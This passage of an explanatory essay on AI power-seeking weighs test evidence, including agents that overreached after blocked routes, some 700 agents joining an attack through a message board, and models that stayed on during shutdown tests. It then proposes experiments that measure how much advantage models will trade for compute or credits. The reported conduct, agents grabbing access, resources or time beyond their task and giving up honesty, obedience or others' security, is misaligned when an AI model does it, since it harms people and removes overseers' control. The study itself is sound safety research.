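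These results can also be read more reassuringly. In nearly all these settings, the great majority of runs showed no overreach. Much of the overreach that did occur followed a blocked route, an impossible task or an unclear instruction, all of which developers can correct. In the tests, clear rules and honest ways to report failure often restored good behaviour. None of the agents is known to have kept gathering power for uses beyond its own task or those of its peers.

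The low rates include runs in which agents had little reason to seek power, so they are a poor guide to what agents will do when they have a strong reason. The 700 attackers were a small fraction of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched, but most of the others never found the message board. Of 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. The 5.1 per cent rate in *Instrumental Choices* averages over runs where the approved route was open and runs where it was blocked, and over models whose rates ranged from zero to 17 per cent.

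There is fairly firm evidence that models sometimes seek access, resources or more time because these help with a task. In some cases they have given up obedience, honesty or other people's security to do so, though the evidence on what they give up is incomplete. The evidence also supports the charge that some systems lack restraint in some situations, but we can conclude much less from it about whether they would always seek more.

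### The missing measurements

Researchers have hardly begun to measure how much models will give up to gain power. The closest tests are the series of increasingly strong instructions to Grok 4 and the follow-up with the Gemini models, which changed the wording of a rule or the routes available but didn't vary the size of the gain against a loss the model was known to care about. An experiment could offer a model extra computing time in exchange for part of its score, then increase the required loss in steps. If the model stopped accepting the trade at a modest loss, a fixed weight on computing time relative to score could explain its choices. If it also stopped at the same point when offered ten times as much computing time, that would suggest something closer to a prohibition.

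Researchers have also done little to measure whether models stop when the task is done. In the shutdown tests, models complied once they had no problems left, which is encouraging, but the tests offered them nothing else to gain by staying on. A better test would give a model that needs 500 credits access to an account holding 50,000, and keep the model running after it finished the job. Researchers could then see whether it took only the 500 credits, added a modest reserve or took the whole balance, and whether it returned what it hadn't used.

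Such a test would also have to vary the goal. Fixing a server, passing a test and solving a security exercise all have an end, but the strongest argument for endless accumulation concerns goals that are never finished, such as calculating the decimals of pi. An agent that stops after fixing a server might not stop if told to make as much money as possible. Azarm and colleagues allowed at most 25 steps per task and ten tasks per run, which they acknowledge may be too short for instrumental convergence to emerge. They recommend tests that last for days or weeks, long enough for an agent to build up control over its surroundings.
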